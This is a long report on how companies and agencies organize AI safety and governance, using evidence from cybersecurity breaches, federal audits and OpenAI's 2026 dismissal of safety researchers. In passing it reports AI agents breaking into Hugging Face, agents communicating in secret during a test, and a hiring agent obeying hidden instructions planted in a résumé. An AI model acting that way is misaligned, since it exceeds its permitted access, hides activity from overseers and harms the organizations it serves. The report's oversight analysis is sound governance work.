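In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details.

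Korbak said instead that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups says that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

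The public evidence can't settle whether the researchers broke a confidentiality rule or OpenAI used the rule to punish them for being too candid. Employees whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something that the rules forbid. To judge, an outsider would need to see the messages, the policy in force at the time, and how OpenAI had treated similar messages from other staff.

Whoever is right, a researcher in Korbak's position needs to know in advance what the job allows. A written agreement could name the evaluator, list the kinds of information that staff may share, and set a deadline for answering requests about anything else. It could also let the evaluator appeal a refusal to the board committee. Such an agreement would protect the company's secrets better than leaving each researcher to guess, and would make it harder for a manager to invent a restriction afterwards.

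### Why departures and reorganizations are weak evidence

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of highly capable AI remained, and he attributed the departures to people "individually giving up." Rosie Campbell, a colleague of Brundage's, gave a similar reason for leaving later that year, according to Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*. Their accounts are worth taking seriously because they saw the work from inside. But Kokotajlo's figure doesn't show how many people OpenAI hired or moved into safety work, or how many researchers left its other teams over the same period.

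Other departures had other causes. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that the Preparedness team's first leader, Aleksander Mądry, moved to a different research job in 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, became an intern on one of the company's healthcare teams after years in management, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* attributes the wider run of exits in 2026 partly to strategy and, citing one source, to poor performance. One executive stepped down because of illness.

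Counts of closed teams are not much more reliable. One article in The Next Web names Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Preparedness as the three safety structures OpenAI has dismantled, while another includes Mission Alignment. The total is three or four, depending on whether Preparedness still exists and whether promoting a mission counts as safety work. Gizmodo found no direct evidence that Heidecke's exit was part of an effort to cut procedures and release products faster, and suggests that OpenAI might still be working out where safety checks belong.

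Two events in the summer of 2026 are weak evidence that embedding safety staff in research teams works better than keeping them in a separate team. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in mid-July, when Preparedness was still a separate team by either account, and the company slowed Astra in August, after the reported split. Two events are far too few to compare the structures, and the break-in itself gave OpenAI a strong reason to be more careful in August.

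Comparing the two arrangements by counting serious failures would take too long. Suppose such failures affect 10 percent of releases under one arrangement and 5 percent under the other. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test, a researcher would need about 430 releases under each. At ten releases a year, one lab would take more than 80 years to produce them all, and its models would be very different by then.

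A lab would learn more by logging when safety staff first saw a model's results, when they first raised a concern, and how long someone with authority took to answer. If it moved its cybersecurity specialists into research teams in January and its biology specialists in July, it could compare the two groups' records for the first half of the year. The groups would differ in other ways, so the lab would also need both groups' records from before January.

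Outside assessors could check what the company reports about itself. METR (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for judging the risk of misaligned AI than reports on a single model at release. METR was writing to its own supporters, but the argument is reasonable, because an assessor who returns every six months could interview safety staff before and after a reorganization. The assessor could ask them in confidence whether they had wanted to delay a release and what happened when they said so.

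A lab could also run a drill in which a few executives plant a false but alarming test result and measure how long it takes someone to pause the model. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI shifted priority from safety drills to continuous red-teaming, in which people attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses. Red-teaming doesn't test whether a manager will stop a launch when a safety researcher asks.

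## What does information security show about centralizing control?

A single lab would need decades of releases to compare two ways of organizing its safety staff. Information security, the work of protecting computers and data from intruders and accidents, allows a faster comparison because thousands of organizations have faced similar threats for years and many have to make their breaches public. Researchers have mostly found fewer breaches in organizations with centralized IT, though their studies can't rule out other explanations. Central control has also failed badly, both when the central team didn't know what its units were running and when it spread the same mistake to all of them.

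### Universities that centralized IT

*Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2020) covers 504 US colleges and universities over four years. Universities suit the question because the chemistry department may buy its own servers at one, while a central office decides what everyone uses at another. Universities with centralized IT decisions had fewer breaches. The association was stronger at universities that were public, did more research, or had a wider mix of systems.

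Maryland Smith's *How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020) summarizes the researchers' explanation that a central office can afford a security specialist when a single department can't, and can send every unit a warning or a fix as soon as it finds a weakness. Both advantages should matter more when a company has many kinds of system to protect, which fits the result. The first advantage is also why the earlier 20-unit calculation favored a shared control.

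Cause and effect could run the other way. A university may spend heavily on security because it has just had a breach, so the researchers related breaches to earlier data on each university. If breaches also lead universities to centralize, any remaining bias would make centralization look worse than it is. The result held when they removed 23 unusual observations and when they tried other statistical models.

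Selection is harder to deal with, because universities do not centralize at random. An earlier version of the study, *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2017), corrected for self-selection when comparing universities that outsourced their security with those that did not. Comparisons of centralized and decentralized universities need the same care. EDUCAUSE Review's *IT Centralization Patterns and CIO Reporting*, which describes a more recent study of 340 institutions, reports that many have centralized because of financial pressure. Poorer universities may hold less research worth stealing, which would make centralization look more effective than it is, or have less to spend on security, which would make it look less effective.

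Breaches were also rare, and only one of the study's 1,278 yearly observations included two. The researchers could therefore compare how likely universities were to have a breach, but they could not test whether centralization makes breaches larger, which is the main risk with a shared control.

### Hospitals, companies and federal agencies

Texas McCombs' *‘Good Complexity’ Can Make Hospital Networks More Cybersecure* summarizes a study of 445 multihospital groups between 2009 and 2017, which also found that groups were more vulnerable when they left strategic decisions to their member hospitals. The groups with the most varied referrals between hospitals were 29 percent more likely than average to have a breach. Many had grown through mergers and never standardized their systems.

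The researchers also estimated that a shared data platform would cut breaches by up to 47 percent in the most complicated groups. The platform converts data from different hospitals to common formats and controls how the data moves. A hospital can use one and still make many of its own decisions, so this supports reliable links between units as much as central authority. But groups that can afford a platform may also have better security staff, which could explain part of the estimated reduction.

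*Data Breach Risk of IT Heterogeneity and IT Centrality in Multi-Branch Corporations* (Mohsin, Farokhnia Hamedani and Iyer, 2025) used a matched sample of 456 US corporations. Breaches were less likely at companies that concentrated their IT professionals, especially if they had a lot of equipment, and more likely at companies with a greater variety of applications. *The Role of Enterprise Systems Sourcing on Cybersecurity Breaches* (Chu and Cavusoglu, 2025) similarly found a security advantage in buying business systems from fewer vendors. Matching makes companies more alike in the characteristics that researchers recorded, but it can't adjust for others, such as how much the chief executive cares about security.

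One study seems to contradict the rest. Pang and Tanriverdi (2017), in *Security Breaches in the U.S. Federal Government*, examined 24 federal agencies from 2012 to 2015 and found fewer incidents at agencies whose employees were spread over more states. They suggest that attackers prefer an agency that keeps its valuable data in one place.

However, the study measures where people work, and an agency with offices in 50 states could still make every IT decision in Washington. The explanation also fits the data poorly. About 30 percent of the recorded incidents involved paper documents, which have little to do with how hackers choose targets, yet the association with dispersed staff was stronger for those incidents than for incidents overall.

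The estimated effect is also large enough to warrant caution. Pang and Tanriverdi scored dispersion from 0, for an agency with all its staff in one state, to nearly 1. Taken literally, their main estimate implies that an agency scoring 0.8 would have 97 percent fewer incidents than an otherwise identical one scoring 0.5. Their method relies on changes within each agency over four years, when few agencies move many staff, so small shifts may be producing an implausibly large number. They also found fewer incidents at agencies with more varied functions, but that result reversed when they used a statistical method designed for counts.

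The university and hospital studies come closest to measuring who makes the decisions, and both support centralization. The federal study is better read as evidence that keeping everything valuable in one place is risky.

### How a warning missed Equifax's dispute portal

In 2017 attackers stole data on 148 million people from Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, according to Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018). They got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, free software for building web applications. The US government had warned companies on March 8 about the flaw, which had the highest possible severity score. Equifax's policy gave staff 48 hours to install a software fix for a critical flaw, but they did not fix this one until August.

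*How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach*, a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives the fullest account of what happened in between.

| Task | Who had it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the warning | Security | The email went to more than 400 people, but not to the developer who knew that Equifax used Struts |
| Passing it on | The developer's manager | The manager received the email and did not forward it |
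| Installing the patch | IT | Nobody could find the vulnerable software, because Equifax had no complete inventory of its systems |
| Checking the result | Security | Scans did not detect the flaw, and staff treated a clean scan as proof that a system was safe |
| Following up | A monthly meeting on threats | Staff discussed the flaw in March and April, then dropped it; the leaders of IT and security did not regularly attend |

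The attackers entered on May 13 through a website for disputing credit records, 66 days after the government's warning. Equifax could not inspect the site's traffic properly because a security certificate had expired the previous November. Employees noticed the intruders on July 29, almost as soon as they replaced the certificate.

Equifax had split the work between its security and IT departments. The chief security officer reported to the company's top lawyer, and the chief information officer, who ran IT, reported to the chief executive. Security set the rules and checked the results, while IT, which had more than 8,000 employees, installed the patches. The chief information officer called patching a "lower level responsibility that was six levels down" and said nobody had told him about the Struts flaw. According to Fortune, Republican staff on a House committee concluded that Equifax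 lacked clear "lines of authority" for security.

Equifax also split the work by geography, scanning for flaws globally but leaving much of the patching to its regions. An analyst in Canada pointed out the mismatch in February 2017 and proposed a project to connect the two processes, but Equifax never formally adopted it. The chief information officer later told investigators that the difference was not "that important."

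The breach meets the conditions for a fragmentation failure fairly well. A developer knew where the danger was, but the warning did not reach them. SecureWorld reports that the email list was out of date and did not include the people responsible for patching the affected website. But the warning could have reached the developer through the manager, who did not pass it on.

Equifax's two main competitors received the same public warning about the software flaw. TransUnion began patching within days, and Experian found a vulnerable server and took it offline. Both kept inventories and used software to verify that patches were in place. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no sign that attackers tried to exploit the flaw at either company. The comparison therefore shows that a better-organized company could remove the vulnerability, but not that doing so prevented an attack.

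Equifax already had a company-wide patching policy and a central team that scanned for flaws, so its case is not a simple argument for centralization. Central staff could not tell who was following the policy. An internal audit in 2015 called this an "honor system," noted the missing inventory, and counted more than 8,500 flaws with overdue patches. Equifax never carried out a formal follow-up audit. It knew about the weakness for two years without fixing it, which is mostly a problem of priorities.

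The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) calls the breach "entirely preventable." That judgment is easier to make in hindsight, because the US government's database rated 2,165 flaws as critical in 2017, about six a day, and a security team can't treat them all as emergencies. A better email list would have addressed only part of the problem. According to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), Equifax's own investigation identified weaknesses in detecting the attack, separating databases and governing data, as well as in finding the flaw.

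### CrowdStrike and the case for staged rollouts

A company that fixed everything that went wrong at Equifax and let one team update every computer at once could still have a single faulty update crash them all. On July 19, 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers running Falcon, its attack-detection software. The update relied on 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. A fault in CrowdStrike's automated check for bad updates had let this one through.

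The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million computers by then. Many could not stay on long enough to receive a corrected file, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

The CrowdStrike failure came from an outside supplier, but an IT department that updates all its business units at once takes the same risk. Some customers had chosen to wait before installing new versions of Falcon, but this did not protect them because CrowdStrike sent its frequent updates about new threats to everyone immediately.

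The usual remedy is a staged rollout, in which a company sends an update to a few computers, watches for problems, and then sends it to larger and larger groups. After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to do this for its threat updates and to give customers more control over when they received them.

Releasing updates in stages leaves the computers updated last unprotected for longer. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, and one update in 1,000 crashes every computer that receives it. Sending each update to all of them at once disables an average of ten computers per update. Sending it to 100 computers and waiting an hour before updating the rest cuts the average to 0.1. If attackers break into one unprotected computer in 10,000 each hour, the wait also allows about one extra break-in.

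With these numbers, the staged rollout is better unless a break-in does more than ten times as much damage as a crash, which it easily could. Shortening the wait to ten minutes raises that threshold to 60 times, and ten minutes is long enough to notice that computers are crashing. For many updates, nobody is exploiting the flaw yet, so a longer wait is safe. Equifax had 66 days between the warning and the break-in, so it could have spent a week on a staged rollout and still finished in time.

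### Security specialists inside product teams

Many software companies combine central rules with local knowledge by placing security specialists in product teams. A central team writes minimum rules for the whole company, such as how quickly teams must fix a serious flaw, and each specialist helps one or two teams apply them. A company that can't afford enough specialists may train one of a team's developers as a part-time "security champion," much as Microsoft uses responsible-AI champions.

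Suppose a team wants to let customers upload photos of receipts. During design, the specialist points out that an uploaded file could contain malicious code and helps the team choose a safeguard that suits the product. If the team wants an exception to a company rule, the specialist has to ask the central team. The central team sees requests from every unit, so it can notice when five teams want the same exception, which may mean the rule is at fault.

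After its breach, Equifax moved in this direction by making "patch champions" responsible for confirming that patches were in place, whatever the scans showed, and by adding application owners to its email list. Before the breach, some business units patched proactively, while the rest of the company waited for the security team to report a flaw. Requiring every unit to follow the company's usual practice could have made the proactive units less safe, which is a good reason for central rules to set a minimum rather than a uniform method.

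There is little evidence on how much this arrangement reduces breaches. *An empirical study of the impact of the IT organization* (Kronhjem) found that the patterns of centralization for IT and cybersecurity were reversed, and concluded that firms should organize the two separately. This gives some support for treating control over tools and control over security as separate decisions. But the study measured how mature firms' security programs were, and a firm with a mature program can still have a breach.

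### How banks check their models

Banks have a more formal mixed design for the models they use to approve loans or estimate possible losses. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise US banks, described it in 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. Business units build and use their own models, but the bank keeps a company-wide inventory that records what each model is for, who is responsible for it, and when it was last validated.

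Validation means checking that a model works as intended. Under the guidance, people who neither built the model nor depend on it should do much of this work. They examine whether its theory and data make sense, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 3 percent of a group of borrowers will default within a year, and 6 percent do. The validators can tell the lending unit to correct the model or restrict its use. The guidance called this "effective challenge," which requires competence, the right incentives and enough influence to get changes made.

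Independent reviewers can still approve a bad model. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's reviewers approved a new way of estimating how much one of its investment offices could lose. The model relied on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller. The office lost about $6.2 billion that year, and the model was only one of the causes. The reviewers were formally independent, but the bank's own inquiry found some evidence that they had hurried under pressure from the business. A safety team that has to finish its tests before a scheduled launch is in a similar position.

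### Why AI is harder to check than a patch

Several of these practices apply to AI with little change. A company can list its AI systems, name their owners, and centrally control which accounts they use and which files they can open, as it can with other software. Equifax's experience suggests starting with the list. Even if the pump company had had an excellent central rule on AI agents, its IT department would not have applied it to a hiring agent it had never heard of.

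Central rules about how an AI system behaves are harder to write and enforce than rules about patching software. Someone who finds the right computer can check in seconds whether it runs a vulnerable version of Struts, but there is no such quick check for whether a chatbot gives misleading advice. What counts as misleading also differs between a mortgage chatbot and a tool that summarizes job applications, and the people who can tell usually work in the units. A central team can require tests and inspect the results, but it will often need those people to identify the wrong answers.

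A clean test result also proves less for a chatbot. If a chatbot reveals another customer's data in one conversation out of 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 test conversations for a 95 percent chance that the leak occurs at least once, and somebody would still have to recognize it. Staged rollouts work well for updates that crash computers partly because crashes are obvious.

Bank validation is similarly hard to apply to AI, because a bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but often no later event proves that a chatbot's summary left out something important. Because vendors can change the underlying model, the inventory would also need to include the version tested, and somebody would have to repeat the tests after each change. An agent needs testing with the permissions it will have in use, since one that is harmless in an empty folder may do damage on a shared drive.

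The university and hospital studies therefore give moderate support for centralizing control over the accounts, permissions and data that AI systems use, because these pose much the same problems in AI as in other software. The studies offer little evidence on whether a central team can make AI more accurate or fair. The finding about varied systems might mean that companies with many different AI tools would gain the most from central control, but nobody has tested this.

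Standardizing on one AI vendor is a harder choice. The security team would have fewer products to learn, in line with what Chu and Cavusoglu found for business systems, but a flaw in the vendor's model could affect every unit at once. A company that standardizes can still stage its updates, for example by moving one low-risk unit to a new model version first and keeping the others on the old version until it has checked the results.

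## Which central structures help companies that deploy AI?

A company that wants central control over its AI accounts, permissions and data needs a way to learn about new systems, judge them and stop them. Five structures are common: an AI inventory, a single approval route with risk tiers, a chief AI officer or committee, a shared technical platform, and a company-wide channel for incidents. Hardly anyone has measured whether these structures reduce harm from AI. Much of the public record on them comes from US federal agencies, which are required to have several of them and whose auditors publish their findings.

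### What federal agencies must do

The current rules for federal agencies are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Every agency must have a chief AI officer, and large agencies must also convene a governance board chaired at deputy secretary level. Every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must publish an inventory of its AI uses at least once a year.

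The strictest rules cover "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it. The law firm Hunton's summary, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, also lists human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal as requirements. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document these practices. If a high-impact system does not meet the requirements and has no waiver, the agency must stop using it.

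Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the guidance as similar to the Biden administration's, so most of it was not new to agencies. Agencies work under different laws and pressures from companies, but a large department, like a conglomerate, has many units with their own managers. Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses in 2025, 70 percent more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

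### An AI inventory

An inventory of AI systems addresses fragmented information. To build one, a company searches its expense reports, contracts and login records for AI products, and asks units what they have built themselves. It records each system's purpose, owner, model version, permissions and most recent test, and owners update the entry whenever any of this changes. On the day engineering at the pump company discovered the problem with hidden instructions, someone could have searched such an inventory for every agent that reads documents from strangers and found the hiring agent.

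A company can roughly estimate how many AI tools its inventory is missing by comparing two searches. Suppose expense reports show 60 tools and login records show 50, with 30 on both lists, so the company has found 80. The login search found half of the tools on the expense list. If the searches are independent, it probably found about half of all the tools, so the total is about 100 and about 20 are missing. Neither search would find free chatbots on personal phones, so the true number is probably higher.

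The evidence that inventories prevent harm comes from ordinary software. Equifax could not find its vulnerable website because it had no inventory, while two competitors that kept inventories dealt with the same flaw in time. There seems to be no similar comparison for AI.

Federal audits show how AI inventories fail. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans and contracts, published no inventory from 2021 through 2024. Yet the agency had used machine learning since at least 2021 to look for fraud in pandemic loans. Its first public inventory, published in March 2026, listed seven uses, all at an early stage. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that six months later the agency's inspector general found a pilot for detecting loan fraud that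 was not on the list.

The SBA is an extreme case, but other agencies have had trouble too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 23 of them and found that only five had given comprehensive information, according to Potomac Officers Club's *GAO Report Provides Progress on Agencies’ AI Use Case Inventory Creation*.

Even a complete inventory may be of little use. GAO found the required information in the Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory, but EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the entries give little detail about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform. A company that wants to use its inventory in an emergency should first decide what questions it will need to answer, then choose the columns to match.

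### One approval route with risk tiers

A single approval process holds every unit to the same standard for similar risks. A team answers a few questions about what its system will do, and the answers determine the system's risk tier. Low-risk systems might get approval the same day, subject to standard conditions, while high-risk ones go to central reviewers, who ask for tests. Approval then triggers practical steps such as creating the system's account.

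Sorting systems into risk tiers saves a great deal of review work. Suppose a company's 20 units together submit 200 systems a year, and a full review takes 20 hours. Reviewing every system fully would take 4,000 hours, more than two people's full-time work. If only 20 systems are high-risk and get a full review, and the other 180 get a half-hour check, the total falls to 490 hours.

The saving depends on teams answering honestly. Suppose teams describe five of the 20 high-risk systems as low-risk. If the central reviewers fully review a random 20 of the 185 systems in the low tier, they have a 44 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. This takes another 400 hours, so making the tiers harder to misjudge would take less time.

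OMB's memo lists categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. An official who disagrees has to write down why and notify the chief AI officer, who can overrule the decision. This is a good design because the team has to justify exempting a system from scrutiny. But the officer can't overrule a decision about a system nobody has reported. The SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses. Its managers told the inspector general that the fraud pilot was not high-impact, although it might flag people's loans as fraudulent, and the inspector general disagreed.

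Pilots are another weak point, because OMB exempts them from most of the requirements. The exemption applies only if the pilot is small and short, the chief AI officer has certified it, and the certification is recorded centrally. A company that wants to let teams experiment could copy these conditions and add an end date after which the pilot's account stops working.

However, both the panel and the literature that GAO consulted for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on AI in small-business programs, identified a cumbersome technology authorization process as a barrier to adopting AI. Staff who can't get approval in time may turn to shadow AI, so a company should track how long its reviews take and how many requests teams abandon.

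The best evidence that reviews affect outcomes is still the handful of products that Microsoft changed after tests. But Microsoft is a developer with large testing teams. A company that buys a finished chatbot can usually adjust the chatbot's permissions and instructions but not the model.

### A chief AI officer or committee

A chief AI officer with the authority to decide for all units can settle disagreements between them, which an inventory or a review cannot do. Typically, the officer writes the common rules, considers requests for exceptions and can suspend a system, while a committee of legal, security and the business units takes the hardest cases to the chief executive.

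Federal chief AI officers have two jobs that may conflict. They must oversee compliance, but the White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) also describes them as "change agents and AI advocates." An officer whose success depends on how many systems the agency adopts has a reason to overlook a missing test. Under OMB's rules, only the officer can waive a requirement for a high-impact system, and the officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days.

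OMB wants the decision to accept an ordinary risk made at the "lowest appropriate level", preferably by the official who is responsible for what the system is meant to achieve. That person knows the work best but probably also wants the system to go ahead. The chief AI officer must therefore set up an independent review before anyone accepts the risk of a high-impact use.

The Defense Department's experience suggests that appointing a central AI officer is not enough. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the department, describes a federated arrangement in which a chief digital and AI officer provides guidance and the military services and defense agencies carry it out. In August 2025 the department moved this officer down a level, to report to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary. GAO and Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep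 pace with department’s ambitions*, both report that the division responsible for safe and ethical AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026.

Committees can lapse without anyone abolishing them. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025 because its organizers had other work, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). When it resumed, it still had no charter setting out its duties or meeting schedule. At the SBA, officials told GAO in April 2026 that an AI governance council was working on pilots. In September, the agency's inspector general found that it had not convened the governance board it was supposed to have.

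None of these audits shows that a weak office led to an accident, and nobody seems to have compared incident rates at companies with and without a chief AI officer. The main argument for having one is that some incidents continued because nobody had clear authority to stop them. A company could get the same benefit by adding that authority to an existing job, as OMB allows federal agencies to do. The SBA's chief information officer is also its chief AI officer, so when that post changed hands several times in early 2025, both roles lost their leader at once.

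### A shared platform with access controls and logs

A shared platform applies some of a company's rules automatically. Units choose or build their own AI tools but connect them to models and company data through one gateway. Each agent gets its own account, which can open only the files it needs. The gateway logs what the agent does, and the central team can close its account.

At the pump company, this would have kept the hiring agent out of the shared drive. The agent might still have obeyed the hidden text in the résumé, but it would have had no customer prices to send. The protection would have worked even though nobody in hiring knew about hidden instructions.

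Of the five structures, a platform also has the best evidence on outcomes. That evidence is indirect because it comes from the studies of breaches at hospitals and other organizations, which covered conventional software rather than AI.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues also observed that teams were more likely to use responsible-AI tools built into the software they already worked with. No one has to promote a fairness test that runs whenever someone uploads a model. However, the researchers did not measure whether the models became fairer.

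Some AI never passes through the gateway. A vendor may switch on an AI feature inside its own product, or an employee may let an agent work under their login, so that the agent's actions appear in the log as the employee's. The platform can also become a single point of failure for every unit, so it needs staged updates and a way for essential work to continue without it.

Logs can also be unreliable. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, collects data on its chatbots' performance, but an inspector general found the data too unreliable to show whether the chatbots work well. A company should check in advance that it can use its logs to identify, for example, which customers received a particular wrong answer.

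### A company-wide incident channel

An incident channel carries warnings between units that otherwise have no reason to talk. Anyone can report a problem, and a central team decides the same day how urgent it is. The team uses the company's inventory of AI systems to find others with the same weakness and warns their owners. Each owner has a deadline to report what they have done, and if an owner misses it, the team goes to someone who can suspend the system.

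Sending every report to everyone would make the useful ones easy to miss. If 20 units together file 500 reports a month, each unit would receive 500. If the central team sends each report only to the three units it is most likely to affect, each unit would receive an average of 75. That is still a lot, so the team should also separate warnings that require action from those that are only for information. The team will sometimes leave out a unit that needed to know, which is a reason to let anyone search the full record.

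Federal agencies have had trouble passing on lessons from buying AI. The agencies GAO examined were not systematically collecting and applying these lessons, according to CDO Magazine's *GAO Urges Federal Agencies to Share AI Procurement Lessons as Adoption Surges* (2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that agencies do so. During the Defense Department council's long break, officials in four parts of the department ran into problems that they said collaboration could have helped with.

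A reporting channel can also be too narrow. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) required agencies to give staff a way to report language-model outputs that violate the government's principles on accuracy and political neutrality. An employee who notices an AI agent opening files it should not need would have to report it some other way. A single channel for any AI problem would be simpler, and the people who receive the reports could sort them.

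No study in this report links an AI incident reporting channel to less harm. Counting reports would not show whether a channel reduces harm, because people will file more reports through a channel they trust. A more useful measure is the time from the first report until every affected owner has responded.

### The three-layer framework

The Stanford and LVMH team proposed the Adaptive Responsible AI Governance framework, which has three layers and combines structures like these.

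| Layer | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Common minimum standards | A charter, standard documents for models and uses, a checklist for spotting high-risk uses, basic legal guidance, and defined roles at head office and in the units |
| Central advice and tools | Fairness and explanation tools, training, technical features built into development platforms, simple reporting, and a way for units to say when a central tool doesn't suit them |
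| Local implementation | Units apply the tools, monitor their models, review their own work and report incidents |

The middle layer is the most distinctive, and it addresses the multinational's trouble turning principles into procedures. Under the framework, head office would test its guidelines on AI systems it has built itself, so that units get a worked example and head office learns which instructions make no sense.

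The team developed the framework after seeing the company's problems and did not test it there, so the case study shows why a company might want these layers but not whether they work. The paper compares the framework with a centralized model that imposes uniform processes and a decentralized one in which every unit improvises. Many real companies already fall between these extremes, so a comparison with another mixed arrangement would be fairer.

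### Should visibility come before control?

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues advise companies to "prioritize visibility over control." They mean that head office should know where units use AI, who evaluates it and how, without supervising the units too closely. A good argument for starting this way is that head office can't apply its rules to systems it doesn't know about, and units may be more willing to report a system if doing so doesn't bring months of review.

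But people often see a risk and do nothing. Equifax's own audit described its patching problem two years before the breach. OpenAI's on-call staff confirmed on June 27 that its agents were communicating in secret, and let the test continue. At the IRS, six of the seven systems an inspector sampled had critical security flaws that the agency had not fixed within the required 30 days (O'Bannon, 2026, *IRS Cybersecurity Program Was Not Effective for Fiscal Year 2026, Says Report*).

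*Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes an audit of the IRS in which four of five AI uses had no testing documents. Managers in the responsible unit said they had checked the data. They agreed that better records would probably improve decisions about risk, but had not made them a priority.

A company with more money to spend on AI safety may benefit more from acting on the dangerous systems it already notices than from finding others. For example, if a company notices half of its dangerous AI systems and acts on 20 percent of those, it deals with 10 percent of the total. A better inventory that lets it notice 90 percent would raise this to 18 percent. If it kept the old inventory but acted on 60 percent of the systems it noticed, it would deal with 30 percent. A company that notices almost nothing should still start with the inventory.

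The framework calls for defined roles and a way to escalate problems, but its list of central duties doesn't include the power to stop a unit's system. A company that adopts it should add that power and decide in advance what each kind of warning will trigger. For example, an agent that opens files outside its stated purpose could lose its access until its owner explains why it opened them.

OMB requires agencies to stop using non-compliant AI systems. But the IRS told its auditors that it would complete impact assessments for high-impact systems already in use by November 2026, seven months after the deadline for documenting such practices. Unless those systems had waivers, the rule called for the IRS to stop using them in the meantime. An automatic limit would be harder to ignore. If an AI system's account expired every 12 months, its owner would have to record a new test to keep the system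 running. The company would need to warn owners well beforehand, so that a missed renewal doesn't shut down an essential system.

### What the two main standards say about roles

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, requires senior management to assign and communicate responsibilities for managing AI, including the job of reporting back to them on how well the arrangements work. Its list of controls also covers defining AI roles and setting up a process for reporting concerns. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the standard.

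The AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organizations document roles and lines of communication for AI risk and make executives responsible for decisions about that risk.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues think that NIST's framework gives too little guidance on dividing responsibilities between parts of an organization. They find ISO/IEC 42001 clearer about accountability but doubt that a very decentralized company would have the capacity to implement it. Salahuddin and colleagues compared five governance frameworks, including these two, and concluded that none covers shadow AI or incidents without an owner in enough operational detail for governments. They wrongly credit NIST's framework with an "Explain" function, so their ratings need checking.

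Certification and surveys of how developed a company's practices are (their "maturity") mostly establish whether structures exist. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Defense Department about one AI use each. Nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to, but four had not identified the system's operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs. These cases show how an organization could score well on structure while knowing little about a particular system. GAO cautions that they can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026 and probably had more.

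Self-ratings are also weak because the raters may be judging their own work. GAO found in *IT Dashboard* that agencies' published ratings of their IT investments did not fully consider risks. A company could check a unit's self-rating by having someone from another unit try to switch off one of the rated unit's AI systems using only the written instructions.

### Dividing decisions at a 20-unit company

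A hypothetical company has 20 units, one of which lends money, and about 200 AI systems. It has to decide what to centralize. A decision belongs at the center if a mistake could harm other units, or if it needs expertise that a single unit can't afford. It belongs in a unit if it depends on knowing that unit's work and any harm would stay there. Many decisions fit both descriptions in part, so the company splits them between the center and the units.

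| Decision | Center | Units | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and permissions | Sets the limits and controls access | Request the access each system needs | One agent can expose every unit's data |
| Choice of tools | Lists what a tool must support, such as logs | Choose any tool that qualifies | Units know what their staff need |
| Risk tier | Writes the questions and the list of uses presumed high-risk; checks a sample | Answer the questions | Similar risks should get similar scrutiny |
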